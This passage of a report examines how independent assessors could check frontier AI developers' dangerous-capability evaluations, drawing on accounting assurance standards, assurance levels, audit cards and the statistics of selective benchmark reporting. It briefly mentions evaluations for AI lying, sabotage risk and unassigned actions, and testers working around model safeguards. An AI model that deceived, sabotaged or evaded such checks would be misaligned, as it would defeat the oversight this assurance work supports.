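# Third-party assurance of how frontier AI developers evaluate their models

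## How developers evaluate frontier models and who checks them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release. The same companies decide which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out those abilities, and which results count as dangerous. In third-party assurance, an independent party examines this work and reaches a reasoned conclusion about it, based on evidence and stated criteria, so that people outside the company don't have to rely only on its word.

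An evaluation is a structured test of a model, of the safeguards around it, or of a company's safety practices. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure ability, for instance in hacking or biology, while others test for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Many use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing power, repeated attempts or extra training. It matters because a model can score low either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough to find it.

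Most of the large developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and states what the company will do when a model reaches one. These thresholds are levels of ability at which the company says stronger safeguards or other action become necessary. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Every policy METR studied for the first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds, which typically concerned help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

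The public learns the results of these evaluations mainly from system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's release and often includes evaluation results, though NPR found that it can give scant detail about how the developer reached them. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Neither can include all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) points out. Anthropic gives this as its reason for showing outsiders what it cannot publish. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gave another reason for outside scrutiny when he said of the companies' testing, "They kind of write their own rules," in an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026).

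### From a feared harm to a release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and worries that it might help a novice, a person without laboratory training, to make a biological weapon. This case is invented, but its steps follow *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes how tests should connect to harms. The paper comes from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The evaluation process runs from the feared harm through tests and results to a decision about the model, and the developer makes a choice at every step.

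An evaluation begins with a description of the harm: who the attacker is, what they already have, and which obstacles they face. The Institute calls this risk modelling. A developer that pictures a novice who only wants written instructions will test only those instructions and won't learn how well the model helps when an experiment fails. The Institute had seen a similar problem in its cyber tests, where performance varied so much between areas that a low result in one did not show how much a model might help in another.

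The capability threshold comes next. The developer might promise stronger safeguards once the model gives a novice substantial help beyond existing tools. Whether a model meets that threshold depends heavily on what counts as "substantial", and perhaps even more on what counts as "existing tools". If these include last year's chatbots, each new model adds only a little help, and the small increases can add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

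Nobody can test such a threshold directly, because doing so would mean having novices make a weapon. The developer therefore needs an indicator, a measurable result that stands in for the threshold, such as matching the score of trained biologists on questions about laboratory work. The Institute wrote that evaluators have to validate such indicators with experts in the field, and it aimed to define in advance which results would count as above the threshold. Doing this in advance matters because a developer that has already seen the score can set the line just above it.

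Choosing a benchmark raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, gives an example in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A quiz about pathogens may measure the ability to create a weapon, or only general knowledge of microbiology. A benchmark's difficulty can also mislead, since a model may fail a very hard one although it could already help a novice with easier steps, or pass a very easy one long before it is dangerous. The question format matters too. Multiple-choice questions are simple to score, but the Institute got a much fuller picture from open-ended ones, which need a careful grading guide.

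Testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can. The Institute's testers reworded prompts, adjusted settings, gave models additional training, worked around safeguards and built software that supplied tools and repeated queries. They said they still had a long way to go before they could claim to be near the most a well-motivated user might achieve. The March 2025 edition of METR's survey lists, among the common elements of safety frameworks, an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's full capabilities. Such an intention does not specify how much effort to make, so a developer short of time can stop early. The developer can also count every refusal as a failure at the task, although a refusal may only mean that a safeguard held on that occasion.

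In the invented case, the feared attacker is a novice, so the Institute would advise writing prompts that reflect a novice's limited experience, perhaps taken from recorded conversations with such users. Clumsy prompts would then be realistic, but they would probably also lower the score. A reviewer would want to know whether the developer had also tried expert prompts, and which result it used. If testers refine their methods on the same questions they later score, the model looks more capable than it is, so the Institute used separate questions for refining and scoring.

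The resulting score means little until the developer compares it with something. If the developer compares the model with biologists, the result depends on whether they had internet access, how long they had, and whether they had any reason to try hard. Biologists do better under generous conditions, which makes the model look weaker by comparison. Small technical details also affect the score, including, according to the Frontier Model Forum, minor changes of wording, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and unnoticed bias in the scoring. The developer decides how many of these variations to try and which runs to report.

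The release decision comes last. If the score reaches the indicator, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the score falls just short, the developer may release the model without those safeguards. A team that wants to launch can argue that the benchmark overstates what a novice could do in a real laboratory. The team may well be right, but it may look less hard for reasons why the benchmark understates it. The Forum warns reviewers about selective use of supportive data and about treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

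Developers can do all of this in good faith. Most of these choices are defensible, and a very cautious developer could make them all in ways that overstate the danger. But their effects add up, and a reader of the system card mostly sees the final score.

### Three kinds of outside check

An outside assessor, meaning any party independent of the developer, can run its own tests, check a claim the developer made, or attest to the process behind that claim. "Third-party evaluation" can refer to any of these, although each is used to answer a different question.

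An assessor that runs its own tests measures what the model can do. In the invented case, biosecurity specialists would get access to the model, bring their own tasks and arrive at their own score. The Forum calls this function robustness. The assessor applies its own methods, or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user might, to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. If the two scores differ, the difference needs an explanation. Matching scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because both parties may have tested the model too lightly, and a second score doesn't show whether the developer chose the right threshold. It is also difficult to ensure that the results of any such test are informative outside its specific settings, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR.

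Checking a claim starts from something the developer has asserted, for instance that the model does not give novices substantial help. The Forum calls this confirmation and describes three ways of doing it:

- Replication, in which the assessor reruns the developer's tests. This may take a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Forum concedes that assessors often have difficulty getting them.
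- Methodology review, in which the assessor examines the design of the tests. For a biological weapon, that could mean asking whether questions about laboratory protocols really capture the step at which experts expect a novice to fail. Mistakes made while running the tests will escape this kind of review.
- Holistic review, in which the assessor follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion about safety. It rests on documents, and these record what the developer designed, which may differ from what it operates.

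METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is a published example of a claim check. METR reviewed the major claims in one section of an Anthropic risk report and assessed, among other things, whether the information provided was adequate.

Attesting to the process is more ambitious, because the assessor would have to conclude that the developer chose its harms, thresholds, tests and level of effort fairly, and that nothing important is missing, such as a benchmark it tried and dropped, a run that came out badly, or a cutoff that moved. A claim can pass a check of its evidence even when the process behind it was one-sided, because the developer chose both the claim and the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit broadly enough to include the process. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims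 and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, are better placed than most to attempt this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of work based on this kind of high access.

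The Forum also describes a function called supplementation, in which outsiders contribute specialist knowledge or extra staff to the developer's own testing. This may improve the tests considerably, but it is not a check on them. When a system card names an outside organisation, readers need to know which function it performed.

This account comes from the industry. In it, the Forum describes what its member firms do or have considered doing, and leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance. In one of its descriptions of confirmation, the third party checks whether the developer's evaluations "match internal requirements". This can catch a company breaking its own rules, but it cannot show whether the rules were any good. The Forum's methodology and holistic reviews also examine whether the tests are valid and the reasoning is sound, but reviewers still work within the developer's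 framework.

### Who does the checking

The field is small, and the same names recur:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research appears in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) as one of the small outside groups, mostly nonprofits, from which Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking support.
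- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that October.
- Transluce is an AI research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations.
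- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that designs and runs its own evaluations, some of them before a model's release by arrangement with the developer.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation sits at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and its founder, Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for verification against public safety benchmarks.
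- Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the partnership announced in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which includes testing models and their safeguards.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that Brundage co-founded to promote audits and work out standards for them; it does not set out to be an auditor, although Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, mentions plans for pilot audits.

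The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. This fairly describes most of the work above, though "entirely" is a little strong given the government institutes.

Better access and more independent assessors would still leave open what standard assessors should measure the developer against. In his interview with Kahn, Brundage drew a comparison with a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested to rigorous safety standards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in August 2025 that frontier capability evaluations lack technical standards, and that this makes different assessors' results hard to compare. In September 2026 evaluators told NPR that there were also no standards for how they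 work with AI companies or what their reports include. The AI Security Institute, in its early account, thought the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Vouching for a process is a more modest task than certifying a model, since an assessor might conclude that a developer tested fairly and completely without promising that the model is harmless. It is still unclear whether an outsider can do even that, and what standard they would use.

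## What an assurance opinion requires

An outsider who vouches for a developer's evaluation process is giving an assurance opinion, and accountants have detailed rules about when anyone may give one. For opinions on anything other than past financial results, the main rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for accountants. Accountants can use it for opinions on a sustainability report, for example, or on a company's compliance with a law. It is a good place to start because the IAASB had to work out in general terms what an independent opinion needs before anyone should rely on it. However, it predates frontier AI, and assessors who aren't accountants don't have to follow it.

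### The parts of an assurance engagement

Under the standard, a practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion that should raise other people's confidence in a piece of information. This always involves at least three parties. In the hypothetical biological weapons case, the developer is the responsible party because it answers for the evaluation process, and the outside assessor is the practitioner. The intended users are those who will rely on the conclusion, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or the public. The developer may also be the engaging party, which hires the assessor and agrees the terms. It can be one of the intended users too, but never the only one. The practitioner can't hold any of the other roles.

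The IAASB distinguishes between what is measured, the underlying subject matter, and the result of measuring it, the subject matter information. A company's financial position is subject matter, and its financial statements are the information. For a frontier developer, the subject matter would be everything it did to evaluate a model, and the information would be its own statement about that work, such as a claim in a risk report that the testing was fair and complete. The assessor gives an opinion on whether the statement is free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions big enough to matter to the people relying on it. A system card that reports nine benchmark results accurately and omits a tenth that looked alarming could be materially misstated, but only if the criteria used to assess it require all ten.

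The assessor needs criteria to judge against. (The IAASB defines criteria as "benchmarks", which here doesn't mean test sets for AI models.) The assessor also needs enough evidence, of good enough quality, and has to weigh evidence both for and against the developer's statement. The assessor asks the developer to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If the assessor can't get the evidence it needs, it has to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

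An accounting firm could use AI specialists for parts of this work, but it alone would be responsible for the conclusion, and it would have to understand AI well enough to judge what they did. The IAASB (2026) has adopted narrow amendments on using external experts, which apply to assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

Before starting work, the assessor must decide whether the engagement meets the IAASB's preconditions. Among other things, the assessor must expect to get the evidence, and the criteria must be suitable and available to the intended users. If a precondition is missing and the parties can't fix it, the assessor must decline the work as an assurance engagement. Disclosing the lack of suitable criteria in a footnote is not enough. If a law requires the assessor to proceed anyway, its report may not claim to follow the standard.

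Some writers on AI use "audit" and "assurance" differently from accountants. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an examination of an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong with the system or which rules it breaks. Assurance, as the paper uses the term, examines the process as well as the outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. It is also often more constructive, because the assessor keeps working with the people involved to reduce risks. The paper treats audits as one large part of assurance.

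A focus on process suits the question of whether a developer tested fairly. Giving the developer constructive advice is harder to reconcile with independence, because an assessor that helped choose the benchmarks would later be judging its own advice. Accountants keep consulting separate from assurance, and the ethics code behind the IAASB's standard lists self-review among the threats to an assessor's objectivity.

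Kim and colleagues also built a prototype with a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but the researchers applied the prototype themselves, and neither system was a frontier model. They also treat anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party, a looser test than independence from the company.

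### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and no opinion

The IAASB recognises two strengths of opinion. Reasonable assurance is the stronger. The assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states its view positively. It might write that, in its opinion, the developer's account of its testing is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and writes only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the account is materially misstated. Readers can easily mistake one for the other, so in a limited assurance report the assessor has to state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance and summarise the work it did.

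In the biological weapons case, an assessor aiming for reasonable assurance would have to understand the developer's internal controls over its results, such as those that prevent an employee from deleting an unwelcome run. The assessor would also have to confirm that those controls exist, and asking the staff would not be enough. For limited assurance, the assessor could rely more on interviews and examine fewer runs. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because assessors test samples, use judgement, and work mostly with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

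Under the IAASB's guidance, users need more assurance for it to be meaningful when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are probably such a case. Reasonable assurance may also be unusually hard to get for these tests, and an assessor that set out to give it can't switch to limited assurance just because it couldn't get the evidence.

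Accountants also do work that involves no opinion. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the assessor and the party that hires it agree on a list of procedures, and the assessor carries them out and reports the findings. The findings must be facts that someone else could verify objectively, and readers draw their own conclusions from them. According to the IAASB, regulators, funding bodies and creditors ask for these reports to support, for example, loan or grant applications. The assessor gives no assurance and must state this in its report, but it must still refuse the work if it knows of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for their purpose.

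### When criteria are good enough

An opinion needs suitable criteria, and the IAASB lists five marks by which to recognise them:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. A score on school chemistry would tell a regulator little about weapons.
- Completeness: information prepared under the criteria leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Criteria that let a developer ignore abandoned tests would probably fail here.
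- Reliability: different assessors who apply the criteria in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias, which rules out a convention of reporting only the most reassuring run.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the result.

Vague descriptions of expectations, such as "fair" and "complete", don't qualify as criteria for an assurance opinion. Two competent assessors could examine the same two weeks of testing and disagree about whether the effort was fair, and the word wouldn't help them settle it.

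More than one set of criteria can be reasonable for the same subject, and the choice can change the assessor's conclusion. In the IAASB's example, one company measures customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolves to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of customers who buy again within three months. Similarly, an assessor could judge testing effort by the hours testers spent on a model or by whether its score was still rising when they stopped. A developer could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

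The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or regulation, or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process, provided they are relevant to users' needs. Criteria can also be developed for a single engagement, but the assessor must make sure they don't mislead anyone, and its report must warn readers that they serve a special purpose. These requirements also apply to limited assurance, so an assessor that lacks suitable criteria for a reasonable assurance opinion can't give a limited one instead.

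### What "fair and complete" would have to mean

An assessor could not give an opinion on the statement "the evaluation process was fair and complete" as it stands, because it combines at least six claims that each require different criteria.

| Claim | What the assessor would compare it with | Do suitable criteria exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The published results match the records of the tests. | Run logs and scoring files | Yes |
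| The developer disclosed every relevant test and run. | A written definition of a relevant run | Mostly, once the parties have written the definition |
| The developer applied its thresholds and cutoffs as it had written them beforehand. | Dated versions of its own documents | Yes, where the documents are specific |
| The tests covered the important harms and measured the abilities behind them. | A list of harms and rules on test validity | Partly |
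| The testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability. | A rule on sufficient effort | No |
| The thresholds mark the point at which stronger safeguards become necessary. | An agreed level of acceptable risk | No |

These answers come from applying the IAASB's five characteristics of suitable criteria, and some are debatable. The claim about matching records is the easiest to judge, because any two assessors would agree on whether a score of 61 per cent in a log appears as 61 per cent in the system card.

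Disclosure takes a little more work. The parties would have to decide whether to count tests that crashed halfway and runs on earlier versions of the model. They could settle those definitions quickly. Getting enough evidence would be harder, because the assessor would have to satisfy itself that nobody had deleted any records, and the developer's written confirmation wouldn't be enough on its own.

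An assessor would check thresholds and cutoffs largely by comparing when they were set or changed with when the results came in. If the developer wrote in May that a score above the biologists' average would trigger stronger safeguards, then changed "above" to "well above" in July after the results were in, the assessor could report the change without judging where the threshold should be. If the developer had only ever promised to "consider" the results, the assessor would have no threshold to check.

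The claim about harms and validity is the most debatable entry. The IAASB accepts that criteria may come from scholarly publications, and researchers have published relevant material. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, notes a list of 46 best practices for designing AI benchmarks. But a benchmark can follow good design practice and still measure the wrong ability. An assessor could report which practices the developer followed, but would have more trouble saying whether the test was valid enough to support a release decision.

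Criteria for effort and thresholds are harder to set. A tester can nearly always try another prompt or tool, so without a stopping rule two assessors would stop at different points, and the criteria would fail the IAASB's reliability requirement. The right threshold depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. An assessor can examine the developer's reasons for its choice, but has no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

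The standard does allow an assessor to give assurance on just one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect. The assessor may then have to state in the report that it doesn't cover the whole subject. An assessor with good access could therefore give an opinion today on accuracy, on disclosure and on whether the developer followed its own written rules. That opinion would be worth having because it would rule out some of the worst abuses, such as moving a cutoff after seeing the score.

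Readers of an assurance opinion may remember only that someone independent approved the testing. Brundage and colleagues call the general problem an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but people draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, some of them internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled and never examine a riskier internal version.

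### Three routes where agreed criteria are missing

There are currently no agreed criteria for effort, validity or thresholds. An assessor that wants to address them can judge the developer against the developer's own safety framework, report facts without giving an opinion, or do the measuring itself.

Judging a developer against its own framework is the most natural approach for an accountant, because it resembles checking compliance with a contract or a law. It works best when the framework is public and specific. For example, a developer might promise to test each model with at least two kinds of extra training, compare it with biologists who have internet access, and have a named committee decide within 30 days. An assessor can check every part of that promise, readers can look up the wording, and the developer has little reason to complain that the standard is unfair. The check might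 also reveal a breach that the developer hadn't noticed.

An assurance opinion can certify that a developer followed a weak policy. A developer that promises only "appropriate" testing will be hard to fault, while a rival that promises a great deal may get a qualified opinion for missing one item, so the more careful company can look worse. Policies also have gaps. When Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta with four broad categories of risk, they judged that the policies fully covered only information security and partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They therefore want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice as well, and to be able to set their own criteria. The IAASB similarly tells assessors to consider who selected the criteria and how much room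 for bias there is in applying them, and it regards an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria.

An assessor who reports only the results of agreed procedures avoids the problem, because the reader makes the judgment. In the biological weapons case, the assessor might compare each score in the system card with the logs, list every benchmark the developer ran on the final model but left out of the card, count the attempts the model had at each task, and record when anyone last edited the threshold. The assessor would report, for example, that 3 of 40 scores differed from the logs and that the card omitted two benchmarks. An assessor can count how much effort the developer made before people agree on how much is enough. Over time, such counts might help them agree by showing what different developers do.

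A weakness of agreed-upon procedures is that the developer and the assessor it has hired usually choose them. If nobody asks for a list of omitted benchmarks, the report won't include one. In an assurance engagement, the assessor decides how much work to do and may have to investigate further when something looks wrong. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, it performs only the procedures on the list. Readers also need enough expertise to judge whether 20 attempts per task is a lot. A regulator with technical staff could do that, but many customers could not, and some would take the assessor's name on the cover as approval. The IAASB's rules allow other parties to join in agreeing the procedures, so a regulator could insist on procedures the developer might prefer to leave out.

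The third route is for an outside body, rather than the developer, to run the tests in one standard way for every company. Developers have reported scores on the same coding benchmark using different subsets of its tasks, different tools and different numbers of attempts, which makes the figures hard to compare. The developer would give the outside body a near-final version of the model shortly before release, perhaps a week, and the body would publish the results at launch regardless of the outcome. If a developer objected that the standard harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions, made its model look worse than it is, the body could also run the tests with the developer's harness and publish both figures. Euro NCAP has similarly used common tests to rate the safety of new cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily.

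At best, evaluations run by an outside party would give the public comparable results from someone with no product to launch, and no developer could quietly leave out a bad one. They would not provide assurance about the developer's own evaluation process, because they would replace it. The IAASB calls such work a direct engagement. A developer can't turn it into an attestation of its own work by attaching a statement accepting responsibility for the results.

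Even good outside measurements would not remove the need to trust the developer, which still sets the thresholds, decides what to release, and uses models internally before any outsider tests them. The outside body would also need criteria for choosing benchmarks and deciding when to stop testing. It might choose more impartially than the developer, but it would know the model less well, and a week is a short time to draw out a new model's full ability. It would also have to check that the version it tested was the one the public received.

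None of the three routes settles what "hard enough" means. For now, the most defensible combination is probably an opinion on whether the developer followed its own framework, with a factual report on what the framework leaves vague. Outside measurements would also be a useful check on the results, as long as nobody presents them as approval of the developer's methods.

### The AI Assurance Levels

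How far readers can trust any of this work also depends on how much the assessor saw and how much it took on the company's word. A paper by Brundage and colleagues, from AVERI and outside co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower end, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they have greater access to non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At higher levels, they take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and internal processes. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

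Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general start at AAL-1, and that those with the most advanced models aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They place AAL-1 at the peak of current practice, with METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They were describing the field as of December 2025, when most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. METR's later work inside Anthropic is a step towards AAL-2, though assessing how much AI speeds up one company's research is much narrower than reviewing all its risks.

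Reasonable and limited assurance, the accountants' two strengths of opinion, describe how sure an assessor is about a given statement. The AALs also take in how much of the company the auditor covered and whether the auditor had to assume that the company was honest. A higher AAL would help a great deal with the claims about records and disclosure, where the obstacle is mostly evidence, but much less with those about effort and thresholds. An auditor at AAL-4 might establish that a developer had hidden nothing and still have no rule for deciding whether the developer's testers should have continued for another month.

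### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge an assessor's work if the report leaves out how the assessor did it. Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, a structured way to give this context, either in a separate document or as part of an existing system card. Throughout the card, assessors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limits of what they found. For instance, an assessor that uses a multiple-choice quiz to test whether a model can help with weapons would explain why it expects quiz scores to reflect what someone could do in a laboratory.

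The card then covers six topics. It gives the auditors' expertise and background, and describes what they evaluated, for what purpose and by what methods. It states what access they had, including whether the model's safeguards were switched on, and how much time, computing power and money they could use. Under the heading of integrity, it explains how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. It also reports whether anyone independent reviewed the work and how readers can request corrections.

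An opinion is more useful if it states when its findings expire, for example after substantial further training or a change in how people use the model. Brundage and colleagues make a similar recommendation, arguing that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies alter their systems. An opinion on a company's accounts for last year still applies to that year, whereas a reader of an AI evaluation usually wants to know about the model that is running now.

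Assessors could adopt audit cards now, because doing so doesn't require agreement on what good testing is, but a card can't make poor testing good. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published by developers and outside bodies between 2023 and early 2025. They scored only how thoroughly each report disclosed its context, so a report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would have earned full marks for review.

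Even by that generous measure, the reports averaged only 0.86 out of 2. They did fairly well at describing what the evaluators had tested (1.25), much worse on access and resources (0.35), and worst on integrity (0.15). All seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on integrity, although these organizations are among those most often named as independent checks on the developers. The work behind those reports may be sound, but readers can't learn from them how the evaluators were chosen or who paid for the work.

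## Checking the choice of benchmarks

An outside assessor can naturally start with the developer's list of benchmarks, which is easy to produce along with the scores, but even an accurate list can mislead. It may leave out part of the feared harm or include only the tests that turned out well. Some questions may be faulty, and some tests may have become so easy that they can no longer rule anything out. An assessor would need different evidence to check for each problem, and would still be left with some uncertainty about each.

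### Gaps in coverage

In the hypothetical biological weapons case, a developer with three good benchmarks on planning and none on failed experiments has tested a lot but missed much of the harm.

Gaps like this tend to occur where testing is expensive. Software can check whether a program runs, but judging whether advice would have rescued an experiment usually takes an expert. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and answers in both are easy to check automatically. Epoch cautioned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way. That is mildly reassuring about the untested abilities, but nobody has measured them.

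Results can also vary a lot within one field, as the AI Security Institute found in its cyber tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for AI agents working alone on the company's own research tasks. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. A benchmark built only from the monitoring tasks would therefore give a success rate about three times as high as one built only from the software tasks.

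To check coverage, an assessor would ask the developer to list the steps that lead to the feared harm and match each step to a test. It would help if the assessor's own experts wrote their list before seeing the developer's, because people find it hard to notice what is missing from a list they've just read. The assessor would then ask why any step has no test. There may be a good reason, such as the test being too dangerous to run.

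The assessor could then report that the developer had tested, say, four of seven steps, but would find it much harder to conclude that the tests covered the harm. An attacker might take a route that neither group of experts thought of, or the untested steps might be the ones that stop most novices.

### Choosing after the results are known

Suppose the developer has six defensible benchmarks for the same ability, and the model is dangerous. Each benchmark has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly placing the model below the danger threshold, and the errors are independent. If the developer commits to one benchmark in advance, the chance of false reassurance is 30 per cent.

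If the developer runs all six benchmarks and then chooses the most reassuring result to publish, it will have a falsely reassuring one to choose unless all six benchmarks are right. Each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, so the chance that all six are right is 0.7^6, or about 12 per cent. The chance that at least one wrongly clears the model is therefore about 88 per cent.

A published score doesn't show whether the developer chose the benchmark before or after seeing the results, but it should persuade readers much less if the choice came afterwards. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and that a harmless model always scores below the danger threshold. A reassuring result on a benchmark fixed in advance should lower the reader's estimate to 23 per cent. If the developer picked the most reassuring of six results, the estimate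 should fall only to 47 per cent.

A developer can bias its choice of benchmarks without meaning to deceive anyone. A team sees an alarming score, examines the benchmark, finds some poor questions and drops it for that reason. The team may be right about the questions, but it didn't examine the benchmarks with comforting scores as closely, and those may have had poor questions too.

Publishing all six results would help, though the developer would still need a rule for combining them. If one alarming score were enough to trigger stronger safeguards, less than 0.1 per cent of dangerous models would be let through. But if each benchmark also had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, that rule would hold back 88 per cent of harmless models. A rule that cleared a model only when at least four of the six scores fell below the line would let through about 7 per cent of dangerous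 models and hold back about 26 per cent of harmless ones. Reasonable people could choose either rule, so the developer should choose before it sees the scores.

The 88 per cent figure holds only if the benchmarks' errors are independent, and in practice they rarely are. Six quizzes about pathogens may all fail to test the same practical skill, and a weak harness could lower every score at once. Suppose that for half of all dangerous models, a shared cause makes the benchmarks either all correct or all wrong, and that for the other half the errors are independent. Each benchmark still has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

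| Benchmarks to choose from | At least one wrongly reassures, independent errors | At least one wrongly reassures, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% |
| 6 | 88% | 59% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% |

Correlated errors give the developer fewer chances to pick a flattering result, but they also make honest reporting less informative. If the errors were independent, all six benchmarks would wrongly clear a dangerous model less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With the partly shared errors, this rises to about 15 per cent. Six reassuring scores may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and an assessor should ask how much the tests have in common before counting them separately.

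A dated test plan and a full log of runs would leave the developer little room to choose what to report after seeing the results. The plan would name each benchmark, its version, the cutoff, the number of runs and the rule for combining results. The developer would give it to the assessor before the first run, so that nobody could backdate it. Software would log every run as it started, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped early. The assessor would compare the plan and the log with the system card, and could also check the log against records of computing use, where a large unlogged test should still show up.

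The developer could still change the plan for a good reason, such as discovering that a benchmark is broken. It would date the change, explain it and publish the results from before and after. Readers could then judge whether the reason would have seemed as convincing if the score had been low.

Even then, a developer often knows from testing its previous model which benchmarks are lenient, so it can write a selective plan without running anything. Staff can also try a few questions informally on a system that keeps no log. An assessor can ask about both practices. METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it tested GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. A checklist takes little effort and makes a false answer harder to excuse later, but the answers need checking against records,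 as any written confirmation does.

### Faulty test items

A developer can choose a benchmark fairly, in advance, and still get a misleading score because the questions or the marking are wrong. The best-documented cases come from programming. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

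OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove bad problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, and three experts reviewed each candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

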